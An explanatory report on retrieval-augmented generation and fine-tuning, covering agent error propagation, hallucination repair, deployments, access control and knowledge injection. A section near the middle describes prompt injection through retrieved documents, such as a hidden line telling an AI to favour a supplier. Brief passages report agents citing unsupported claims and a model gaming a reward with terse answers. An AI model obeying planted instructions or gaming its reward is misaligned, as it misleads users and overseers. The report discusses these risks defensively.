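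Repeated search also gives an early mistake more chances to do harm. *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), explains that an agent adds each intermediate conclusion to its working notes, which shape its next query. If a conclusion is false, the next search may return passages that happen to agree with it, making the agent more confident. A self-check may not help, because the same model does the checking and may share the bias that caused the mistake.

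In the headphones example, suppose the first search returns the 2023 handbook, which gives customers 30 days to return anything. The agent then searches for "30-day refund rule for electronics". Those words match the old edition better than the new one, which gives 14 days for opened electronics. The second search therefore returns the old edition again, and the agent has two citations for the outdated rule.

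Mishra and colleagues argue this without measuring how often it happens. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in deep research agents, which plan a task, search the web many times and write a report. The agents were tested on 100 tasks chosen because they tended to cause hallucinations. For the five agents with usable data, between 0.2% and 1.8% of actions rested on an earlier hallucination. But across all six agents, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source.

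Most false claims did not lead to a further wrong step, even on tasks picked to be hard. But a small share of actions can affect many reports. At a rate of 1.8%, an agent that takes 50 actions per report would build on a hallucination nearly once per report on average, and if that happens early, much of the later work may depend on the error. The researchers had to reconstruct most runs from what the products displayed on screen, so they could not count errors in hidden steps.

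*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examines individual runs and finds the pattern the survey predicts, in which an early wrong candidate survives later checks. It also describes runs that reach the right answer through unsupported intermediate steps. A test that grades only the final answer would count those runs as successes.

### Checking and repairing the answer

A system can also check an answer after the reader has written it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to handle a sentence that fails this check. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages in model-written answers.

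A fine-tuned detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. By the human labels, 740 of the 916 contained unsupported text. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, which the system never repaired. A program then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The system deleted each claim that scored below 50%, replaced it with a sentence from the source, or had a small model rewrite it.

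One answer said that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes went wrong, as when it swapped a claim about the ambiance in a restaurant review for a complaint about the menu.

The team had three language models judge each answer before and after repair. The study is hard to summarise in one number because of these judges.

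| Judge | Flagged before repair | Flagged after deletion | Flagged after rewriting | Drop from rewriting | Clean answers it recognised as clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 28.4 points | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 70.5% | 20.9 points | 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 1.5 points | 2.3% |

The same rewritten answers improved by 28, 21 or 1.5 points, depending on the judge. The last column explains much of the difference. People had found 176 of the 916 answers clean, but Gemma flagged nearly all of those too. Even if rewriting had made every answer as clean as those 176, Gemma would still have flagged 97.7% of them, a drop of 1.5 points, the same as the measured drop. Gemma's low figure is therefore not evidence that the rewriting failed.

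The same calculation casts doubt on the high figure. Qwen flagged 74.4% of the clean answers, so a perfect repair should have lowered its rate by about 19 points, from 93.6% to about 74%. The rate fell by 28 points after rewriting and 39 after deletion, so some of the drop must come from changes to text that the human annotators had accepted. The most likely reason is that a shorter answer gives the judge less to flag, though the annotators may also have missed some errors.

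With all three judges, every repair lowered the error rate. Deletion lowered it most, followed by replacement and then rewriting. That order is more trustworthy than the size of any reduction. Anyone using an automatic judge should first test it on answers that people have found error-free, since a judge that marks most of them as wrong can't give a usable error rate.

The order is also not a ranking of quality. Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%, and deleting the entire answer would give a hallucination rate of zero. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which version was more useful.

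The repair system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which annotators had found no errors, because the model that checked the claims was too strict. Annotators had not marked 60% of the flagged claims that the team could match to the human labels. Each flagged answer needed about nine checks, plus three rewriting attempts if the system used that method.

### Training the parts of the system

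Fine-tuning can improve a retrieval system without training the documents' content into the language model's weights. A developer can train the model to ignore irrelevant passages, decline to answer, or ask what the user meant. These skills still apply when the documents change.

An early example is RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2024. They trained a reader on questions paired with a document that contained the answer and several documents that did not, along with example answers that quoted the relevant text. This gives the reader practice at picking the right passage out of search results. In some training examples, the researchers left out the document with the answer so that the reader would also memorise part of the material.

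#### Rewarding a model for declining

Joren and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed set of "I don't know" answers can backfire. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a score. For each answer, a program searches web pages saved for that question, and a second model checks whether the pages contradict the answer. The reward *r* is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1.

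A model could then collect the full reward by declining every question. To prevent this, the training also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the original. *D*_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how much weight that difference gets. The easiest way to gain reward is to keep the answers that were already right and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". When β was too low, the model learned to write very short answers with little information.

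After training, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The model declined to answer 55.2%. The share it answered correctly fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. Its average score on ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics and coding, barely changed, from 61.6 to 62.2.

Despite its name, binary retrieval-augmented reward uses retrieval only to score answers during training. In the tests, the model answered from its weights, with no documents in the prompt. The results show that a model can learn to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, but not how well it would detect that retrieved passages lack the answer. The canary questions showed that a reader in a retrieval system needs to detect this. Chen and colleagues could presumably train for it the same way, with search results in the prompt.

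#### Asking what the user meant

Sometimes the question is ambiguous. If a bank's assistant has just recommended two credit cards and the customer asks about the rewards on "this credit card", a search can't determine which card the customer means. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, trained models to recognise such questions and ask a clarifying question in reply. The team works at IBM, and its best model is a 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite, fine-tuned with LoRA.

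The system runs the model once before the search, when it reads only the conversation, and again afterward, when it also reads the retrieved passages. The passages may show that a question that looked clear has several answers. If a user asks about "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic, for instance, the model can point out that Welsh, Breton and Cornish all did.

The 3,509 training examples include 742 that look ambiguous but aren't. For example, if the user has mentioned working in the Northeast division, a later question about "this division" needs no clarification. The table gives the share of test questions that each model sorted correctly.

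| Model | Ambiguous | Looks ambiguous but is clear | Plainly clear | All 383 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 92.4% | 90.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 48.1% | 72.5% | 73.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better than the small model at spotting ambiguity, but it also flagged half of the questions that the conversation had already settled as needing clarification, which users would find tiresome. GPT-4o missed half of the ambiguous questions.

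The test favours the fine-tuned model because the test questions and its training data came from the same process. After the search, it sorted all 196 questions correctly, a suspiciously good result. The researchers had gathered passages for many of the ambiguous examples with a broader search than usual, and the model may have learned to recognise the larger set of passages. A related Granite model kept its lead over the prompted models on questions about banking and telecommunications, which weren't in the training data. This makes it less likely that the model had learned only the training subjects, but doesn't rule out that it relied on the size of the passage set.

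He and colleagues measured when the model asks a clarifying question and whether it offers the right options, but they didn't measure whether the final answers improved. Most of the work is in preparing the data, because people had to review the ambiguous examples and the lookalikes by hand. Users also have to go through an extra exchange before they get an answer.

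## What have organisations learned from running retrieval systems?

The tests described so far mostly use fixed questions and documents. In an organisation that runs a retrieval system, staff keep changing the documents and users ask whatever they like. Different users can also access different files, which most benchmarks don't test.

### Seven ways to fail

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), an early account of this work, draws on three systems built at Deakin University in Australia. One lets PhD students upload research papers and ask questions about them. Another, the AI Tutor, answers students' questions from 38 course documents and videos. The third, an experiment on biomedical papers, used GPT-4 to answer 1,000 questions from retrieved passages. The team then read the answers that an automatic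 grader had marked wrong.

The table lists the failures they found. The examples, from the retailer's handbook, are illustrative.

| Failure point | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The documents don't hold the answer, but the system gives one | The handbook has no rule on gift cards, and the reader invents one |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The right chunk ranks too low | Section 7.2 comes twelfth, and the program keeps ten chunks |
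| Not in context | The search finds the right chunk, but a later step drops it | The program cuts section 7.2 to fit a length limit |
| Not extracted | The reader has the right chunk but misses the answer | The prompt holds both editions, and the reader gives the 2023 limit |
| Wrong format | The reader ignores the requested form | The assistant asks for a table and gets a paragraph |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed | "Time limits apply to opened goods" |
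| Incomplete | The answer leaves out something that was in the prompt | Asked for all refund limits, the reader gives only one |

A test of short factual questions would miss wrong formats, vague answers and most incomplete answers, though a shop assistant would notice them quickly. Barnett and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred, so a team can use their list to decide what to look for but not what to fix first.

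### From prototype to daily use

Most systems seem to have stayed in trials for a long time. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025. Twelve rated their systems below level 7 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, where level 7 means that a prototype works in real operating conditions. Several said that a basic system was easy to build and gave good first results, and that problems began with real company data. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and the interviews are well over a year old, but the researchers had no retrieval product to sell.

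These interviews also suggest that adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as adoption. All 13 of these companies would be adopters if trials counted, but at most one would be if only systems at level 7 or above counted. Published shares of companies that "use RAG" come mostly from surveys by investors and software vendors, who benefit if retrieval looks popular.

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, took almost three years to get from prototype to launch. The first prototype dates from July 2023 (Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). In an early pilot with 1,000 invited users, 70% found the answers useful, but the system sometimes presented false information as fact, reportedly mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions (Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*). Two public pilots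 then drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The service opened to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026 and covers 80,000 pages of guidance (Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

### Invented links at Bloomberg

Bloomberg, the financial data company, ran an assistant for its own staff for a month, with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe three recurring problems. The assistant made up plausible web addresses, it cited real documents that did not contain the claim, and users often could not find the relevant sentence in a long document even when the citation was right.

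The team's fix splits the reader's work into two steps. A model first copies passages word for word from the retrieved documents. A program then checks each passage *p* against the document *d* that the model cites for it, by measuring what share of the passage's five-word sequences also occur in the document:

$$\text{overlap}(p,d)=\frac{|G_5(p)\cap G_5(d)|}{|G_5(p)|}$$

Here *G*₅ is the collection of five-word sequences in a text. A 24-word passage has 20 of them, so if 15 also occur in the document, the overlap is 75%. The program keeps the passage if the overlap is above 70%. If the overlap is lower but not zero, it keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for another retrieved document that matches and corrects the citation. If there is none, it drops the passage. A second model call writes the answer from what remains.

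Kabra and colleagues tested this on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open-weight Llama models. Subject experts had named documents that would be enough to answer each question.

| Method | Cites a document the search did not return (8B / 70B model) | Cites at least one document the experts named (8B / 70B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for citations | 31% / 18% | 52% / 73% |
| Prompt asks for a citation after every sentence | 54% / 23% | 47% / 71% |
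| Copy, check, then write | 0% / 0% | 77% / 93% |

Asking the smaller model for more citations produced more invented ones. The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because the second call receives only passages that the program has matched to a retrieved document. A match does not show that the document is current or that the passage answers the question. The method suits answers that stay close to the source's wording, and newer models might invent fewer links without it. The method added about two seconds to a ten-second response.

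Bloomberg then ran the system for five months with more than 200 users. Its rate of thumbs-up ratings was 28% higher, in relative terms, than the basic system's, and 90% of users kept using it. Kabra and colleagues caution that the interface, the search and the mix of users also affect such figures. The ratings also don't measure error rates, since a user can like a wrong answer.

### Other reported results

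Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has tested its support agents on live traffic. The main result in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) concerns an agent that handles questions about card delivery. Customer satisfaction was 37 points higher than with earlier versions of the agent but 10 points lower than with expert staff, measured by net promoter score (the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not). The share of cases that needed no human rose by 29 points over earlier versions.

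Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise satisfaction by passing the hard cases to people, but that would have lowered the share of cases handled without them, and here both figures rose. However, the gains are measured against the bank's own earlier agents, and would look large if those agents were weak. The new agents also rely more on step-by-step procedures and customers' account records than on searching documents, so the results are weak evidence about retrieval alone.

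Most other reports measure time, cost or opinion:

- Subramaniam and Fowler (2025), in *Emerging Patterns in Building GenAI Products*, describe a chatbot that the consulting firm Thoughtworks built for a life sciences company with 17,000 research reports. Complex searches that had taken days or weeks now take minutes.
- *A survey* (2026) timed staff as they looked for answers on a company wiki and with a chatbot. The chatbot saved about 80% of the time on simple questions and 95.5% on questions that needed a calculation, which are also the ones where a wrong answer is easy to overlook.
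- *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (2025) credits the vendor's call-centre product with 38% shorter calls at a client it does not name, so nobody outside can check the figure.
- Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering RAG Systems for Real-World Applications*, had 100 people try five systems built with Finnish organisations and others. About 91% of the 22 people who tried a city council's system rated its answers accurate, but many participants were not experts in the subjects, so this is a measure of how convincing the answers were.

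Reports of failures are even rarer. A company that abandons a system has little reason to write about it, so published cases probably make retrieval look more dependable than it is.

### Documents that nobody maintains

A demonstration of a retrieval system usually runs on a few clean documents. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) describes what changes when a team connects the system to all the company's data. One document calls a product "Enterprise Security Gateway", another "ESG" and a third "the gateway", while the product's configuration limits sit in a spreadsheet that the software never read properly. A better embedding model might connect the three names, but it can't recover the limits. Sayyad writes from experience and gives no measurements, but Brehme and colleagues' interviewees report much the same problems. Their information was spread across systems in PDFs and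 images, and abbreviations meant different things in different documents.

Tables are especially easy to damage. Chunking may separate a table from the paragraph that lists its exceptions. Scanned pages need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into text. Hasan and colleagues used OCR on more than 200 Finnish farming documents and note that its mistakes limit how well a search can match the text. No later check would catch a misread digit in a refund limit, because the answer would agree with the stored text.

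Outdated documents are harder to detect, since an embedding search does not favour the current version, as the 2023 handbook showed. According to jxnl.co, a consultant's site, traditional search engines also weighed how recent and authoritative a page was. A retrieval system can do the same if each chunk is labelled with its date, its owner and whether the document is still in force. In the AI Tutor, simply adding the file name and chunk number to the retrieved text helped the reader find what it needed.

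Someone then has to keep those labels correct. In the retailer's case, whoever manages the handbook would have to remove the 2023 edition from the index on the day the new one takes effect. At Ring, which makes home security cameras, staff add content for the support chatbot, evaluate it and only then move it to the live system. Kim and Singh, writing with Jagadesan of Amazon's cloud business in *How Ring scales global customer support with Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases*, also report a 21% lower cost for each additional region. Amazon owns Ring and sells the service that Ring uses. Adobe's prototype for supporting its developers lacked a good way to keep content up to date with its sources, according to *Adobe enhances developer productivity using Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases*, an Amazon post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub.

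### Search in a growing collection

Sayyad also warns that a query that works on 10,000 documents may behave very differently on a larger collection. This can happen even if the search is just as good at comparing texts. In a simple model, a collection has *n* chunks and each wrong chunk has a probability *q* of scoring higher than the right one, so on average *nq* wrong chunks rank ahead of it. If *q* is 1 in 5,000, that means two chunks in a collection of 10,000, and the right one is still in the top ten. In a collection of 200,000, about 40 chunks rank ahead of the right one, so the language model never receives it.

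This is also why operators try to search fewer chunks. If a filter on product or region removes 95% of those 200,000 chunks, the expected number ranked ahead of the right one falls back to two. Two of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees recommended a separate system for each department or project for similar reasons.

Search at the computer maker Dell often missed the right article, even with a product filter. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested it on 115 questions they had generated from support articles. The right article was among the final ten results for about half of the questions, and among the top three, which the reader receives, for 37%. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the test accepted only the article behind each question, and a near-duplicate may have held the same answer.

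The team then tried a popular remedy in which a model rewords the question and the system searches with both versions, then merges the results. The share of questions with the right article in the top ten fell to between 44% and 48%. The share with it in the top three rose to 41% at best, which could be due to chance. Searches took about a fifth longer. According to Medrano and colleagues, many of the extra results repeated what the system already had or gave partly conflicting advice, and displaced useful ones.

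Subramaniam and Fowler reached the opposite view at the life sciences company, where they found it worthwhile to have a model write five versions of each question, but they publish no figures. Dell's result may also not apply to real users. A model that writes a question from an article tends to use the article's words, so rewording the question helps less. Short, vague questions typed by employees might benefit more from rewording.

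Company jargon also causes search errors. Glean, which sells search inside companies, trains a separate embedding model for each customer. General models don't know a company's own terms, according to an engineer cited in jxnl.co's *Fine-Tuning Embedding Models for Enterprise RAG* (2025). Glean claims that search typically improves by 20% after six months of learning from users (jxnl.co's *Why Glean Builds Custom Embedding Models for Every Customer* (2025)).

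### Testing on real questions

A team can test many things before launching a retrieval system, so Barnett and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can be validated only while running. They are right, though, that developers are poor at guessing what users will ask. Bloomberg avoided this problem by running a pilot, keeping the real questions and having experts name the right documents for them.

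Such test sets are expensive. *CARGO* (2026) describes a technical support assistant, already in production, with a curated test set of only 30 questions. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a team could not reliably tell whether an update had helped. With 500 questions, the margin is under three points. Test sets also go out of date, because the correct answers may change when the documents do. Eight of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees relied mainly on people reading the answers, and only two used automated evaluation with AI.

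Nubank uses language models as graders, but only after people have agreed on what a good answer is. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high. They found that scores from simulated conversations correlated strongly with results from real customers, which is the best evidence here that testing before release can work.

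Sayyad advises testing the search separately from the answer. To do this, a team must log which chunks the search returned for each question, which of them entered the prompt and what the reader wrote. Without these logs, the team can't tell which of the seven failures occurred when it receives a complaint. Subramaniam and Fowler also repeat their tests on the live system, because its performance can change after launch.

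### How permissions work at query time

Search inside companies is hard partly because employees have permission to open different files, according to *How Glean CEO Arvind Jain Solved the Enterprise Search Problem*, a page about Glean by its investor Sequoia Capital. Five of the 13 people Brehme and colleagues interviewed named access management as a challenge.

When the program builds the index, it copies each document's access list from the system where the document is stored and attaches that list to every chunk of the document. A chunk from the salary file might be labelled "human resources, directors".

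When an employee asks a question, the system takes the employee's identity from the company's login service and looks up the groups the employee belongs to. It must not take this information from the text of the question, where anyone could type "I am a director". The search then considers only the chunks whose access list *A*(*d*) shares at least one group with the user's groups *G*(*u*):

$$A(d)\cap G(u)\neq\varnothing$$

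The permission filter has to run before or during the ranking. Suppose a trainee is allowed to read 5% of the chunks. If the system first picks the best 20 and then removes the ones the trainee can't read, only one will be left on average, even when the trainee's permitted files contain a good answer.

Copied access lists go out of date when someone changes teams or a file becomes confidential. A careful system therefore checks permissions at the source just before it builds the prompt, and includes only documents the user may still open. The model can't reveal a passage that is not in its prompt. Instructing it to keep certain passages secret is much weaker, since a user may get it to reveal them anyway.

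The same rule has to cover anything the system stores. Barnett and colleagues recommend storing answers to frequent questions to save time and money. If one of those answers came from the salary file, the system must not give it to a trainee who asks the same question. The system also has to remove deleted files from its index.

A permission filter can only enforce the company's access settings, and those may be wrong. If someone left a list of planned redundancies in a folder that all staff can open, perhaps nobody ever noticed it. A search system may bring it up when an employee asks about job security, even though the filter is working correctly.

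### Hostile text in documents

The language model receives its instructions and the retrieved passages as one text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts to follow. An attacker who can get a document into the collection can therefore give the model instructions. For example, a supplier's brochure might include a line, perhaps in white text on a white page, instructing any AI system to recommend the supplier's product. An employee who asks the system for a comparison may never see that line.

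Subramaniam and Fowler call language models "gullible" and recommend guardrails, which are separate checks on the user's question and on the finished answer. The first check misses a hostile retrieved passage because the passage does not come from the user, and the second misses its effect if the answer looks normal. A system also needs to check the passages, though that check can fail too.

The risk from hostile passages depends on who can add documents and what the system can do. Only a few people can edit the staff handbook, but anyone can send a support ticket or an email. A system that only writes answers may give a false one, or include a link that sends data to the attacker when someone clicks it. If the system can also send messages or change records, a hostile passage may cause it to do so with the employee's permissions, so operators have reason to require a person's approval for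 such actions.

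## Can fine-tuning put the same knowledge into the model?

When a company trains a model further on its own documents, a program feeds the text through the model and compares the model's prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights to make the real token more probable. The quantity it lowers is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\;=\;-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta\big(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\big)$$

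Here *w*₁ to *w*_T are the tokens of the text, θ is the model's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the model gives a token based on the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning usually lowers the same quantity but counts only the tokens of the answer.

Suppose the retailer's handbook says "The manager of the Harlow depot is Inger Sandvold", an invented fact, and treat the name as one token. Before training, the model might give the name a probability of 1 in 100,000 after the preceding words, a loss of 11.5 on that token. After enough passes, the probability might be 95% and the loss 0.05, so the model can complete the sentence. But the training loss doesn't include the probability of the name after "Who do I ring about a late lorry from Harlow?", or of "Harlow" after "Inger Sandvold is in charge of". Training may raise both probabilities, because every wording uses the same weights, but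 a low loss on the handbook sentence doesn't guarantee it.

### Memorised text and usable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how large this gap can be. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew every text the models had seen. Each biography gave six facts, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

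With one biography per person, a model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. Varying the text made a much bigger difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
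| One | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, the pair trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birthday and the university, instead of to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read almost every fact right after the person's name. If the retailer's handbook lists its depots once, in a fixed order, a model could likewise tie Sandvold's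 name to the previous entry.

These models were trained only on biographies, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that other researchers later confirmed the effect in the pretrained Llama-7B. A commercial model's training on much of the web should still help, since in the biography experiments, varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy on people who had only one.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording may still leave a gap in what the model learns if every version states the fact in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each that all kept the description and the name in the same order.

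The largest model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name. When they had put the name first, its accuracy was 0%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help.

The same pattern may affect facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is tentative because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 has no trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt, so the reversal curse affects only answers from memory.

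Later work suggests the cause is the way such models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks but doubled the number of training tokens. A company with a short handbook could more simply write each important fact in both directions.

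### Commercial fine-tuning services

Most companies that fine-tune a closed model have to use the vendor's service, which hides the training method and offers only a few settings. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested five such models, three from OpenAI and two from Google, by training each on question-and-answer pairs for up to 30 passes. Some pairs contained new facts from September 2024 news stories and profiles of invented people. Others changed something the model already knew, such as a medical guideline or the name of a function in a programming library. The table shows the OpenAI models' accuracy.

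| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, question as trained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, question reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, date moved to the future (the model should decline) | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people, question as trained | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, question reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Changed guideline, question as trained | 96% | 60% | 72% |
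| Changed guideline, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Renamed function, question as trained | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed function, used in code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

One fact used in training was that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. After training, a model had learned to give the number after a particular string of words. It answered 103 when asked for this temperature, 93 when the question was reworded, and 103 when the question asked about 2025.

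Reworded questions were a smaller problem than changed facts. GPT-4o mini answered nearly all the reworded news questions correctly after seeing only one wording of each, but it wrote correct code with a renamed function only 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that an update is harder because the model has to replace the old fact everywhere it is used. If so, the retailer would find it harder to train in a change to its refund limit from 14 to 21 days than a new rule. The comparison is rough, because the tests on changed facts also required the model to apply them, while the reworded questions required only recall. On the invented people, the models didn't clearly improve at questions that required using a fact, such as whether someone weighs more than 150 pounds.

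Google's models memorised at most 6% of the new facts and none of the renamed functions. When asked about the invented people, they mostly replied that they knew of no such person. Wu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning service's training was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline to answer.

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team reported the best accuracy over all training lengths. But the team trained on only one wording of each fact, and the biography experiments suggest that varied wordings would have helped. The models date from 2024 and both companies have since released several generations, so the figures don't describe today's services. Anyone can repeat the test with the public dataset, but the news questions would need replacing because newer models' pretraining data may cover September 2024.

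### Training on many restatements

Active Reading, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, relies on studying each document in varied ways. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) first have a model read a document and propose ways of studying it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or writing a quiz. The model then applies each strategy to the document and writes new text, and the team trains the model on all of that text.

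They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of questions, SimpleWikiQA and FinanceBench. SimpleWikiQA consists of the 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Some FinanceBench questions need only a fact from a company filing, while others require calculation or reasoning. The models answered without access to the source documents.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding a fact | FinanceBench, all questions |
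|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, strategies for the type of test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |

Plain continued pretraining, which repeats the documents, taught the model little. Active Reading scored about four times as high on SimpleWikiQA and matched the same model given the right article in its prompt. Its advantage probably comes from variety, because the quiz-style text contained the test answers slightly more often than the Active Reading text but was much more repetitive.

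Accuracy on questions that need reasoning over a filing remained low. The scores are also slightly too high, because the team tested each model every 2,000 training steps and reported the best result.

The method needs a lot of generated text. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for each of the last four rows. They estimated that the SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, or roughly 6,000 articles, so they generated more than 600,000 words per article. Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words, while paraphrases had stopped helping long before. The 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from its own text (66.3%) than from text by a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%), so a larger model is not needed to write the text.

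When the team trained on 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply, though the larger set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. The wrong answers were often near misses. For a question about who received a certain award in 2010, one model's answer was Geoffrey Hinton, who had received it in another year. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing the generated Wikipedia text with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text restored the accuracy, but required a far longer training run.

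The team then applied the method to all 6 million articles, generating a trillion tokens and training on 8 trillion, half of them ordinary text. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3%. This is a large gain for a model of its size, but it still misses three quarters of the questions. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and on a programming test from 48.0% to 39.4%. Its general knowledge score barely changed, from 66.4% to 65.5%.

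### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at questions it could already answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they gave it each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They split the rest into three grades by how reliably the model answered.

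They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When accuracy on the test questions was at its best, a model had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

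$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned all the examples about 36.4%.

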